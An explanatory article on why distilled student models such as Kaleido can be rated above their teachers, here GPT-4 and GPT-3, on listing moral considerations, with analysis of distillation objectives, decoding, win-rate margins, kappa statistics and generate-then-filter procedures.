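# Why distilled students can be rated above their teachers on normative judgment, and what that implies for value learning

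## Teachers, students and how normative judgment is scored

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly for compression. A large language model is slow and expensive to run, and a smaller one trained on its text can often do a narrow job almost as well. One would expect the student to be slightly worse than its teacher, since copying should lose some of the teacher's ability without adding any.

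Some students are rated above their teachers. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) trained a small model on everyday cause-and-effect statements that GPT-3 had written, and human raters accepted more of the small model's statements than of GPT-3's. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result for their system Kaleido on normative judgment, meaning judgment about what is good, right, owed or relevant to a decision. Raters preferred Kaleido's lists of values, rights and duties to those of its teacher, GPT-4.

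A model that learns only from another model's answers can be rated above it on normative judgment. The reason matters beyond compression because value learning, the project of getting AI systems to learn human values from data, relies on human judgments, which are the expensive part of that data. If students reliably improved on their teachers' moral judgment, models could supply many of these judgments themselves. That would not work if the higher ratings came from how researchers put the question to raters, because the students' judgment would be no better than their teachers'.

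### The training objective and its apparent ceiling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along a text gives the probability of a whole answer. To distil from text, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer each one, and adjusts the student's parameters so that those answers become more probable. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, the loss is −log P_student(y | x). It is near zero if the student already gave that answer a probability close to 1, and large if the student gave it almost none. The student minimizes the expected value of this loss over the teacher's answers:

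$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{teacher}}\left[-\log P_{student}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Kim and Rush (2016) developed this whole-answer objective for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Earlier methods trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each word. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) still lists the two approaches as the standard families in translation. West and colleagues point out that training on whole answers needs only the teacher's text, so it works with a model like GPT-3, whose full probabilities outsiders cannot see.

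The ceiling follows from a standard identity that splits the loss L into two terms. The first is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Neither term depends on whether y is right, and the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, with the same rate of good and bad answers.

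Training even penalises a student for giving sound answers more often than its teacher does. Suppose that on some question the teacher gives a sound answer 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. A student with the same 80/20 split has a loss of 0.50 (in natural logarithms). A student that gives the sound answer 95% of the time has a loss of 0.64, and further training would push it back towards the teacher's error rate.

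This argument is valid, but it applies only to a student that trains on everything the teacher writes, reaches the exact minimum, and then samples its answers the same way the teacher does. Real students are smaller than their teachers, train on a finite sample of answers, and have their own pretraining. Developers often discard some of the teacher's answers before training. Some use a different objective, such as reverse KL divergence, which favours a few of the teacher's most probable answers over the full distribution. The two systems being compared may also choose their answers differently, which can make even identical models score differently.

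### Choosing an answer from the probabilities

Suppose a toy model has to name one consideration that bears on telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. It writes its answer in two steps. The probabilities are invented, and the last three columns give the chance of each complete answer at three values of the temperature T.

| Complete answer | First step | Second step | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
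|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | "Honesty" 0.40 | (ends) 1.00 | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Duty of care | "Duty of" 0.50 | "care" 0.40 | 20% | 27% | 16% |
| Duty of candour | "Duty of" 0.50 | "candour" 0.36 | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| Duty of loyalty | "Duty of" 0.50 | "loyalty" 0.24 | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Economic well-being | "Economic" 0.10 | "well-being" 1.00 | 10% | 2% | 19% |

At T = 1, the chance of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its two steps, which for "Duty of care" is 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%.

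Sampling at temperature T raises the probabilities at each step to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 concentrate probability on the likeliest options, and temperatures above 1 spread it more evenly. The share of economic well-being, which is irrelevant to the lie, falls from 10% to 2% at the low temperature and rises to 19% at the high one.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Here it picks "Duty of" and then "care", an answer half as probable as "Honesty". Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step. With two beams, it extends both "Duty of" and "Honesty" and finds the mode, or most probable answer, which is "Honesty".

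Suppose one copy of this model samples at T = 1 and another uses beam search. The first names an irrelevant consideration one time in ten, and the second never does. Raters would favour the second, although both have the same parameters. "The teacher's level" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies how the teacher picks its answers.

Kim and Rush trained students on the teacher's beam-search output, as a stand-in for its mode, even though the top sequence held on average only 1.3% of the probability in German–English translation and 2.3% in Thai–English. When both decoded greedily, their best student scored 4.2 points higher than an undistilled baseline on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The student hardly needed beam search because training had built the result of the search into it. West and colleagues preferred to sample from the teacher, because using only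 the mode discards most of its distribution. That is a serious loss for a list of moral considerations, where variety matters a great deal.

### Listing, labelling and deciding

"Normative judgment" covers at least three tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Lying to a friend, a worked example from Sorensen and colleagues, illustrates all three. Their 31,000 situations include a cluster of 62 like it. Listing means naming the considerations relevant to the act, which here include honesty and the friend's well-being but not economic well-being. Labelling means saying whether each consideration supports the act, opposes it, or could do either. Honesty opposes the lie, the friend's well-being supports it, and a consideration that could do both is labelled "either". A verdict says whether to tell the lie, all things considered.

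Getting to a verdict takes some way of weighing. Sorensen and colleagues tried a simple sum, multiplying the relevance R of each consideration v to the act a by its valence, or direction, V:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

Suppose honesty has relevance 0.9 and counts as −1, while the friend's well-being has relevance 0.8 and counts as +1. The total is −0.1, slightly against the lie. Adding "friendship" as a supporting consideration with relevance 0.7 raises the total to +0.6, even though the lie is the same. The formula is easy to inspect, and a user can set any consideration to zero, but relevance is not moral weight, and adding considerations can change the result.

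*MoReBench* (2025), a set of moral dilemmas with scoring rubrics by philosophers, scores how a response lists considerations in two ways. It credits the response for identifying the key ones, which is coverage, and for not highlighting irrelevant ones, which is part of accuracy.

Many tests skip all this and ask only for the verdict. One prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) allows three replies, which are easy to score: "It's good," "It's wrong," or "It's acceptable." In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that predicting popular verdicts is a different skill from moral reasoning. They compare it to arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes.

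Their own experiment, on six models from 2024 and early 2025, shows that a model can do well at one of these skills without doing well at another. Raters compared the models' answers with the best non-expert answer for each case, as selected by the researchers. GPT-4o beat the humans at identifying morally relevant features but not at drawing clear conclusions. Llama 3.3 was the only model to beat them on conclusions, but it did not beat them at identifying features. In a second experiment, where the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than humans at finding them.

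Newer models are very good at listing the criteria for judging answers to moral dilemmas. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write rubrics for 100 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, and an automated judge measured how much of the philosophers' content the models' rubrics included. Three frontier models captured 84–89% of it, and four small models captured 81–86%. When the same models wrote open-ended analyses, the frontier models scored 68–72% and the small ones 54–58%. Llama 3.1 8B trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 3 points at listing criteria and by 17 at writing an analysis.

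Zhu and Lazar attribute the low open-ended scores largely to a failure of elicitation, since a good analysis need not mention everything. The listing score is also generous, because it rewards hits without penalizing padding. It is therefore less surprising when a small student matches a large teacher at listing, and the match is weak evidence of how well the student weighs what it lists.

### Win rates, item scores and agreement

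One of two common ways to score such answers is pairwise comparison, in which raters see the outputs of two systems side by side and choose one. The win rate is the share of comparisons a system wins, and 50% means parity. For Kaleido, raters judged which of two lists was more correct, which was more complete, and which they preferred. Their instructions were to ignore correctness when judging completeness, to avoid ties where possible, and not to overthink.

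Two raters compared lists for each of 200 situations, giving 400 comparisons per system. If those comparisons were independent, a system evenly matched with its opponent would win between 45% and 55% of them about 95% of the time, so a win rate of 53% would be weak evidence that a system was better. A win rate also doesn't measure whether either list was good.

To compare many systems, researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict how likely one is to beat the other. In Kilov and colleagues' results, GPT-4o leads humans by 0.33 at identifying features, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons.

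Item-level scoring rates each statement separately. West and colleagues had three raters accept or reject each statement, and the acceptance rate was 73.3% for GPT-3 and 78.4% for the student trained on its unfiltered output. This is an absolute score, but it doesn't penalize omissions. A list containing only "honesty" scores 100%, while a list of twelve considerations with two bad ones scores 83%, even though the longer list might be judged far more complete.

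Either method depends on raters responding to the same thing, and raw agreement is weak evidence that they do. Kilov and colleagues report that on average 72% of raters chose the majority option. Their simulation confirmed that this is above chance, but the margin is smaller than it looks, because if eight raters flipped coins, an average of about 64% would still be on the majority side.

Kappa statistics correct for this. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance,

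$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree.

Three raters might mark 100 considerations as good or bad, with all three choosing "good" on 91 and only one choosing "bad" on each of the other 9. All pairs of raters agree on the unanimous items and one pair in three agrees on the split ones, so P_o is (91 + 3)/100 = 0.94. But 97% of all marks are "good", so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942, and kappa is −0.03. If the marks were divided evenly between good and bad, with the same 9 items split, P_e would be about 0.5 and kappa 0.88.

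The same pattern appears in real data. When Sorensen and colleagues had three raters check the considerations GPT-4 had written for Kaleido's training set, 97% of individual marks were "good" and the raters were unanimous on 91% of items, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.04. The researchers attributed the low kappa to the skew in the data, and they are right that it does not show that the raters often disagreed. But the result leaves open whether the raters could recognize a bad consideration.

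*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows how measuring agreement separately for each category can reveal disagreement that the overall rate hides. Two examiners judging dogs' eyes agreed on 88% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.18. Agreement was 94% for the common category and 22% for the rare one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends replacing kappa with the statistic AC1, which stays high when the data are skewed. When the task is judging a teacher's mistakes, AC1 would hide poor agreement on them, because mistakes are the rare category.

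A high kappa shows that raters agree, but they may agree because they share a bias. If most of them prefer longer lists, they will agree on the longer list whether or not its extra items belong there.

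## Kaleido against GPT-4: the student that was rated higher

In 2023, Sorensen and colleagues had GPT-4 write ValuePrism, a large dataset of moral considerations, and then trained much smaller models, called Kaleido, to reproduce it. The training did not use raters' opinions, and raters only checked the data and judged the finished models' output.

### ValuePrism

The situations in ValuePrism come from people who used the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gives a moral verdict on any act a user describes. From 1.3 million entries, Sorensen and colleagues removed those that were not actions or had nothing to do with morality, reduced toxic and sexually explicit material to about 5%, and kept 31,000. Many of these read like attempts to trick the model, such as giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf or killing a potato to save a frog. The largest cluster, with 732 entries,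 is about stealing bread to relieve hunger.

For each situation, the researchers asked GPT-4 for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", as well as rights and duties. GPT-4 labelled each consideration "supports", "opposes" or "either" and wrote a short explanation of it. One visitor had described driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get his wife to a hospital. GPT-4 listed safety, well-being and respect for the law as values, access to healthcare and safety as rights, and protecting one's family, obeying the law and driving responsibly as duties. It wrote an average of seven considerations per situation, for a total of 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties.

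All 218,000 considerations cost $1,043.80, or about half a cent each. Having three crowdworkers check a tenth of them cost $4,680, which is about 45 times as much per consideration.

Sorensen and colleagues chose GPT-4 for its breadth. In an informal comparison, they could write more precise lists, but GPT-4's lists often included more considerations. The crowdworkers suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the lists were complete, because making a suggestion required extra typing, and respondents in a separate survey reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

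### Training the students

The students started out as Flan-T5, a family of open models from Google that could already follow simple instructions. Sorensen and colleagues trained five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on a mixture of four tasks:

- **Generation:** read a situation and name one value, right or duty that bears on it.
- **Relevance:** read a situation and a consideration, and answer whether the consideration is relevant.
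- **Valence:** give the consideration one of the same three labels.
- **Explanation:** write a sentence or two on how the consideration relates to the act.

GPT-4's output supplied the answers for the generation, valence and explanation tasks, with about 175,000 training examples for each. The relevance task also needed irrelevant considerations, which GPT-4 had not written, so the researchers made them by pairing each situation with considerations from other situations. For example, they labeled punctuality as irrelevant to making a dinner that only the cook likes.

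This method takes little effort, but some of its labels will be wrong. If GPT-4 listed safety for one situation and omitted it for another where it also matters, the second pairing can enter the training data as "irrelevant". As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, the model really learns to predict whether GPT-4 would have listed a consideration. Its relevance scores had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who called each consideration relevant.

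Training the 3B model took 19 hours on two A100 GPUs. The researchers chose the training settings at this size and used the same ones for the other sizes, where they may not have been the best.

Raters later compared GPT-4 with a system built around the trained model. The model generates 100 candidates, and the system drops near-duplicates and those with low relevance scores. Sorensen and colleagues set the cut-offs to maximize the word overlap between the system's lists and GPT-4's on held-out situations, so even this last adjustment used no information about what raters like.

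For comparison, the researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the same data, but this one writes its whole list in a single pass.

### The head-to-head results

None of the 200 test situations appeared in the students' training data. The table gives each system's win rate against GPT-4, in percent, for overall preference, coverage and accuracy.

| System | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
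|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 11B | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |
| Full system, 3B | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| Full system, 770M | 57.9 | 67.3 | 60.8 |
| Full system, 220M | 44.9 | 59.0 | 50.8 |
| Full system, 60M | 32.0 | 53.0 | 37.1 |
| Single-pass student, 3B | 42.5 | 37.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.5 | 49.0 | 39.8 |

The three largest full Kaleido systems beat GPT-4 on every measure. Their lead is widest on coverage and narrowest on overall preference, so raters often judged Kaleido's list more complete without preferring it overall. Kaleido's lists were slightly longer, with about eight items to GPT-4's seven.

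Size made a large difference up to 770 million parameters and almost none after that. Going from 220M to 770M raised the overall win rate by 13 points, while going on to 11B added 0.4. Accuracy on the relevance task followed a similar pattern. On held-out examples, where guessing would score 50%, the 60M model scored 66%, the 220M model 84%, and the three larger models 87–89%. The smallest model was therefore a poor judge of its own candidates. It was also worse at generating them, and we can't tell from these results how much each weakness lowered its win rate.

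Sorensen and colleagues showed raters only the names of the considerations, without explanations or labels, to test the choice of considerations by itself. This also hid some mistakes. For the act of showing a picture to one's blind child, the 3B system listed creativity as a supporting value, which looks reasonable without its explanation that the picture would help the child "view the world through new eyes". Hiding the explanations would also have hidden any similar mistakes by GPT-4, and when raters judged explanations separately, the 11B model and GPT-4 scored about the same.

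### Which differences exceed the sampling error

The range of 45–55% given earlier for evenly matched systems assumes that all 400 judgments are independent, but two raters who see the same pair of lists may tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between their judgments and p is the win rate, the standard error is at most

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{400}\,(1+\rho)}$$

For a win rate near 50%, this gives a standard error of 2.5 points if the raters are independent (ρ = 0) and 3.5 points if the second rater always repeats the first (ρ = 1). A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so a system's win rate has to differ from 50% by more than 4.9 points in the first case and 6.9 in the second to fall outside that margin.

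The 11B and 770M systems beat GPT-4 on all three measures even with the wider margin. The 3B system, which Sorensen and colleagues treat as their default, also exceeds that margin on coverage and accuracy, but its overall lead of 5.5 points falls within it. Raters agreed only slightly more than chance on overall preference, with a kappa of 0.17. Using that as a rough value for ρ gives a margin of 5.3 points, which the 3B system barely exceeds. Its overall win is weak evidence, because the five sizes and three measures make 15 comparisons, and chance alone would push about one of them past a 95% margin.

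Among the smaller systems, the 220M model clearly beats GPT-4 on coverage and is level with it on accuracy. Its overall deficit of 5.1 points exceeds only the narrower margin of error. The 60M model's 53.0% on coverage can't be distinguished from a tie, and it clearly loses on the other two measures. These margins don't account for the possibility that a few crowdworkers made most of the judgments, which would widen them.

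The form let raters call two lists equal, so the win rates also depend on how the researchers scored ties. The paper states no rule, but the published figures suggest that each system got half a win. If every judgment were a full win or a loss, each rate would be a multiple of 0.25 points. The study reports 33 win rates, counting variants of the 3B system, and 13 of them, including the 770M system's 57.9%, cannot be such multiples even after rounding. All 33 fit multiples of 0.125, which is what half-wins produce. If the researchers had discarded ties, the number of judgments would have varied between systems, and some rates would probably have ended in .2 or .7. None does, and no multiple of 0.125 rounds to those endings. Counting ties as half-wins pulls win rates towards 50% and makes them slightly less noisy, so if anything it makes the margins above a little too wide.

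### The single-pass student lost

Sorensen and colleagues write in their abstract that people preferred the lists from "our system" to GPT-4's. This is true, but only of the full system. The abstract does not mention that the single-pass student lost to GPT-4 by 7.5 points overall, 12.1 on coverage and 10.0 on accuracy. All three losses exceed the wider margin.

A 3B model trained on GPT-4's lists was rated lower than GPT-4 when it wrote lists the way GPT-4 does, as the ceiling argument implies. It was rated higher only when it could generate 100 candidates and discard most of them.

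The 3B full system scored 13.0 points higher than the single-pass student overall, 27.2 higher on coverage and 18.9 higher on accuracy, when both were compared with the same opponent. The obvious explanation is the full system's procedure for choosing candidates, but the two students were also trained differently. The model in the full system was trained to write one consideration at a time and to do three other tasks, while the single-pass student was trained to write whole lists. The extra tasks probably explain little of the gap, because a model trained on generation alone predicted GPT-4's considerations almost as well as the model trained on all four tasks. Training on one consideration at a time may have mattered more, but the study didn't test this.

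GPT-4 did not use the same procedure. Its lists came from ValuePrism's test split, so each was a single answer in which GPT-4 also had to write the explanations and labels. A fairer test of the student's judgment would have GPT-4 propose 100 considerations, score them for relevance and drop the duplicates. If GPT-4 gained as much from this as the student did, it would probably be rated higher again. The study therefore shows that a small model with a good selection procedure can produce lists that are rated above a large model's first attempt, but not that the small model is better at judging what matters morally.

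### The researchers' own explanations

Sorensen and colleagues called it unintuitive that a student should surpass its teacher, and suspected two reasons. The first is that the students are still fairly large and may have become very good at a single task by generalizing from a large dataset. The second is that the relevance score acts as a critic, removing poor candidates before anyone sees them. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, repeats both explanations and the same win rates.

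The experiments did not isolate the effect of specialization or of the selection procedure, but they limit how much each can explain alone. The single-pass student was also specialized, with the same size and data as the 3B system, and it still lost. The 60M model used the full selection procedure but won only 32% of comparisons overall, fewer than the single-pass 3B student. Beating GPT-4 seems to have required both a capable student and a way of choosing among its candidates.

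The evidence for the critic in particular is weak. Without the relevance filter, the 3B system's overall win rate fell from 55.5% to 51.9%, a difference of only about one standard error.

### Other tasks and newer models

The student outdid its teacher only at producing lists of considerations. The 11B model just matched GPT-4 at labelling considerations as supporting or opposing an act, and it was clearly weak at verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues turned Kaleido's lists into verdicts with the weighted sum described earlier and compared them with four sets of human verdicts. Kaleido agreed with 48–78% of the human verdicts, depending on the set, while Delphi, which had trained on human verdicts, agreed with 78–87%. On the set where Kaleido did worst, always giving the most common answer would have scored 47%.

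On *ETHICS*, a benchmark of human moral judgments, Kaleido averaged 43.7% against 40.6% for ChatGPT. It did much better on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant and clearly worse on everyday moral judgments. ChatGPT was not Kaleido's teacher, so this result is little evidence on whether students can surpass their teachers.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later compared Kaleido with GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. The test used 200 statements from psychological questionnaires, each tied to a value that does not appear in ValuePrism. The models had to classify whether the value was relevant to the statement and whether the statement supported or opposed it (valence). Kaleido scored 83.5% on relevance and 82.5% on valence, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8% and 87.5%. With 200 items, neither gap is large enough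 to rule out chance.

The relevance scores are also hard to interpret. All 200 statements support or oppose their values, so all are relevant. Unless Ye and colleagues added irrelevant pairs, a model could score 100% by always answering "relevant". Their own model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, beat both Kaleido and GPT-4 Turbo, with 90.0% on relevance and 91.5% on valence. Besides ValuePrism, it had trained on other items from the collection that supplied the test, which gave it an advantage over the other two.

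Most later work has used ValuePrism as a source of data. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) includes it in a large training mixture meant to help models produce varied answers. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses it as the largest of six datasets for mapping how values relate to one another, and *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses it to test predictions on subjective questions. The dataset of clinical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is also called VALUEPRISM but is unrelated.

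Other researchers have used GPT-4's considerations as a standard for judging models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) recommends datasets of this kind for testing whether a model presents every reasonable answer to a question. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) runs such a test with material from the Kaleido study, checking, for each listed value, whether any sentence in a model's response expresses how that value connects to the situation. This kind of test gives a model no credit for a consideration that GPT-4 overlooked in 2023, so the scores could not show that a student had improved on its teacher, even if it came closer to the standard than other models did.

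The closest thing to a repeat of the Kaleido result with a 2026 model has this limitation. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give several perspectives on a situation, using cleaned-up considerations from ValuePrism as reference perspectives. The small models first learned to imitate responses that a 14-billion-parameter model had written from these references. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for covering more of the references without repeating themselves.

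An automated scorer then measured how well each model's answers matched the references for test situations. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.2, and GPT-5.4, which was instructed to give multiple perspectives, scored 39.2. With the same kind of instructions, the small model had scored 27.3 before training. The trained model wrote each answer in a single pass, with no pool of 100 candidates to filter, so a small specialist evidently doesn't need a filter to beat a large general model on this measure. But it was trained on references from the same source as the test and rewarded for matching them, whereas Kaleido's single-pass student had only imitated GPT-4's lists.

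Fu and colleagues also tested the models on a separate benchmark of social and political questions, where another model judged how well the answers represented different viewpoints. The small model improved there too, from 0.337 to 0.428, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher at 0.441.

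## Generating many candidates and filtering them

Kaleido's student model lost to GPT-4 when it generated its output in a single pass, but the full system, which generates many candidates and filters them, beat GPT-4. The result therefore depends heavily on the procedure as well as the model. Sorensen and colleagues filtered the student's candidates using the student's own relevance scores. West and colleagues instead filtered the teacher's output before training, using a filter based on human judgments.

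### Kaleido's procedure, step by step

The system first uses beam search to look for the 100 most probable considerations in a situation, each a single value, right or duty. Beam search returns each wording only once, but many wordings mean nearly the same thing.

The model then switches to its relevance task and scores every candidate by the probability it gives to the answer "relevant". The system sorts the candidates by score and goes down the list once, keeping a candidate only if it passes three tests:

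1. Its relevance score reaches the cut-off for its type (value, right or duty).
2. It doesn't share too many words with any item of the same type already on the list.
3. Its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, isn't too close to the embedding of any of those items.

The filtering uses seven cut-offs: three for relevance, three for embeddings and one for shared words. Sorensen and colleagues set them using a word-overlap score that penalizes both missing and surplus words, which favours lists about as long as GPT-4's.

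The table shows the procedure applied to one act, driving at the maximum speed of the road. The items marked "kept" are six of the eight in the 3B system's published list. The scores, the rejected candidates and the relevance cut-off of 0.60 are invented.

| Candidate | Type | Relevance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Value | 0.97 | Kept |
| Duty to follow traffic laws | Duty | 0.95 | Kept |
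| Right to safety | Right | 0.93 | Kept |
| Public safety | Value | 0.91 | Dropped: too close to "Safety" |
| Efficiency | Value | 0.88 | Kept |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | Duty | 0.86 | Dropped: too close to "Duty to follow traffic laws" |
| Rule-following | Value | 0.82 | Kept |
| Law-abiding behavior | Value | 0.78 | Kept |
| Punctuality | Value | 0.41 | Dropped: below the cut-off |

Some repetition gets past the filter. Rule-following and law-abiding behavior are almost the same consideration, but they share no words, and their embeddings evidently differed enough for both to be kept. The system also compares only items of the same type, so safety appears as both a value and a right. For high-fiving someone because their dog passed away, it listed compassion as both a value and a duty.

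### The filter's effect at equal length

Sorensen and colleagues tested several variants of the 3B system against GPT-4, whose lists averaged 7.0 items. The last three columns give win rates in percent.

| Variant | Items | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| No duplicate removal | 8.2 | 50.0 | 60.5 | 52.9 |
| Verbose | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
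| No relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Concise | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |

Comparing the default with the version without a relevance filter is misleading because removing the filter also added three items to the average list, which raised coverage. The verbose version keeps the filter with looser settings, and its lists are almost exactly as long as the unfiltered ones. At that length, the filter adds 6.1 points overall and 4.7 points each on coverage and accuracy.

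If all the judgments were independent, these differences would be between 1.4 and 1.8 standard errors, so none is convincing alone. All three favour the filter, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same raters made all three judgments about the same lists.

Removing duplicates helped about as much, though it involves no judgment about what is relevant. With 8.2 items in both versions, it raised the overall score by 5.5 points, coverage by 4.6 and accuracy by 6.0. It also removed most of the candidates, reducing 100 to about 11 on its own in the version without a relevance filter.

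### What the relevance score measures

Half of the relevance task's training examples were GPT-4's considerations for the situation, and half were mismatched ones from other situations. If common considerations turn up among the mismatched examples as often as they do in the whole dataset, the ideal score for a consideration v and an act a is

$$r(v, a) = \frac{p(v \mid a)}{p(v \mid a) + p(v)}$$

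where p(v | a) is the share of v among the considerations GPT-4 would write for that act, and p(v) is its share across all acts.

Suppose autonomy makes up 10% of what GPT-4 would write about gambling with one's boss and 5% of what it writes in general. Its score is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 0.67. Financial well-being might make up 5% for this act and only 0.25% in general, which gives a score of 0.95. Autonomy would rank higher in the generation task because it is more probable, but financial well-being ranks higher in the relevance task because it is more specific to the act. The filter therefore gives lower scores to considerations that fit almost any situation. This may be how it improved the lists using only GPT-4's own output.

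It is less clear that the score tracks what people find relevant. Larger models were much better at recognizing GPT-4's considerations, but they agreed no better with people. The correlation with human relevance ratings was 0.28 for the smallest model and 0.25 for the largest.

These correlations probably understate the filter's usefulness. GPT-4 had written every consideration in that test for the situation in question, and pairs of raters gave the same answer about relevance 90% of the time. With so few considerations in dispute, there was little variation to predict. A test that included plainly irrelevant considerations would probably have given a higher correlation.

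The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Kaleido* warns users not to read the score as a measure of importance. A minor consideration that GPT-4 nearly always mentions can outrank a crucial one that it seldom mentions. The filter will also tend to reject considerations that GPT-4 consistently overlooks, even when the student proposes them.

Generating 100 candidates also creates a risk of contrived ones, such as a supposed benefit of an atrocity. Sorensen and colleagues checked for this with ten clearly good acts, such as making a friend smile, and ten clearly bad ones, such as genocide. The system returned nothing in favour of the bad acts or against the good ones. The researchers called this limited evidence, and 20 extreme cases can't show how the system handles milder ones.

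### A critic trained on human judgments

West and colleagues trained their critic on people's opinions. Crowdworkers judged 10,000 of GPT-3's cause-and-effect statements, one worker per statement, and a small classifier learned from 8,000 of these judgments to predict which statements people would accept. The researchers describe the combination of teacher and critic as a new, better teacher:

$$P(x) \propto P_{teacher}(x) \times A(x)$$

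A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts statement x and 0 if it rejects it. Filtering deletes the rejected statements from the training data.

Human raters accepted 78.5% of the original 6.5 million statements. Deleting the fifth of statements that the critic rated lowest raised this to 88.4%, slightly above the 86.8% for a comparable collection written by people. The strictest filter left 2.5 million statements, of which raters accepted 96.4%.

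A filter's strength depends on how much more often it keeps good items than bad ones. If it keeps a share k_good of the good items and k_bad of the bad ones, then

$$\frac{\text{good}_{after}}{\text{bad}_{after}} = \frac{\text{good}_{before}}{\text{bad}_{before}} \times \frac{k_{good}}{k_{bad}}$$

A filter that keeps good and bad statements at the same rate only makes the collection smaller. Based on the published figures, the strictest critic kept about 47% of the acceptable statements and 6% of the others. Losing half of the good statements hardly matters in a collection of millions, but it would ruin a list of moral considerations, where every good item lost reduces coverage.

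The human judgments gave the critic information that GPT-3's probabilities did not provide. West and colleagues also tried filtering by the probability GPT-3 assigned to each statement, but this separated good statements from bad ones much less well. The critic caught garbled events, such as having "a fire in the bath", and contradictions, such as a man who can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing it.

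The students improved as their training data improved. On a separate set of events written by people, raters accepted 78.4% of statements from the student trained with no critic, 82.9% with a lenient critic, and 87.5% with the strictest one. The strictest critic improved the training data by 17.9 points and the student by 9.1. This gain is consistent with the ceiling argument, because the student was copying a filtered collection that was better than GPT-3's usual output.

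The student trained on unfiltered data also beat GPT-3, by 5.1 points, so the critic's filtering can't explain that lead. With 1,000 test inputs, the lead is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. But the comparison was easier for the student than the name GPT-3 suggests, because a smaller and cheaper version called Curie wrote the inferences about the events' causes and effects. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, wrote only the events. The researchers tested GPT-3 by the same method. Their claim that the student is 100 times smaller is true of Davinci but not of Curie.

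The two models may also have chosen their answers differently. GPT-3's answers came from nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%, so it can still pick some fairly improbable ones. West and colleagues don't state how the student picked its answers. If it used greedy decoding or beam search, that could explain part of its lead.

### When checking is easier than generating

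Generating many candidates and filtering them makes sense if a model can recognize a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains why this often holds in reasoning tasks. Checking a solution only requires testing whether each step is valid, whereas generating one requires finding a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion.

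*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) illustrates the difference with Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding a valid one can require searching an enormous number of routes. The paper also proves that a language model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones while its chance of generating a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance starts out tiny, the model can check answers well and still almost never produce a correct one.

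In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged accurately was higher than the share they had got right. But a checker that called every step correct would be accurate on exactly the share of steps the model had got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than such a checker.

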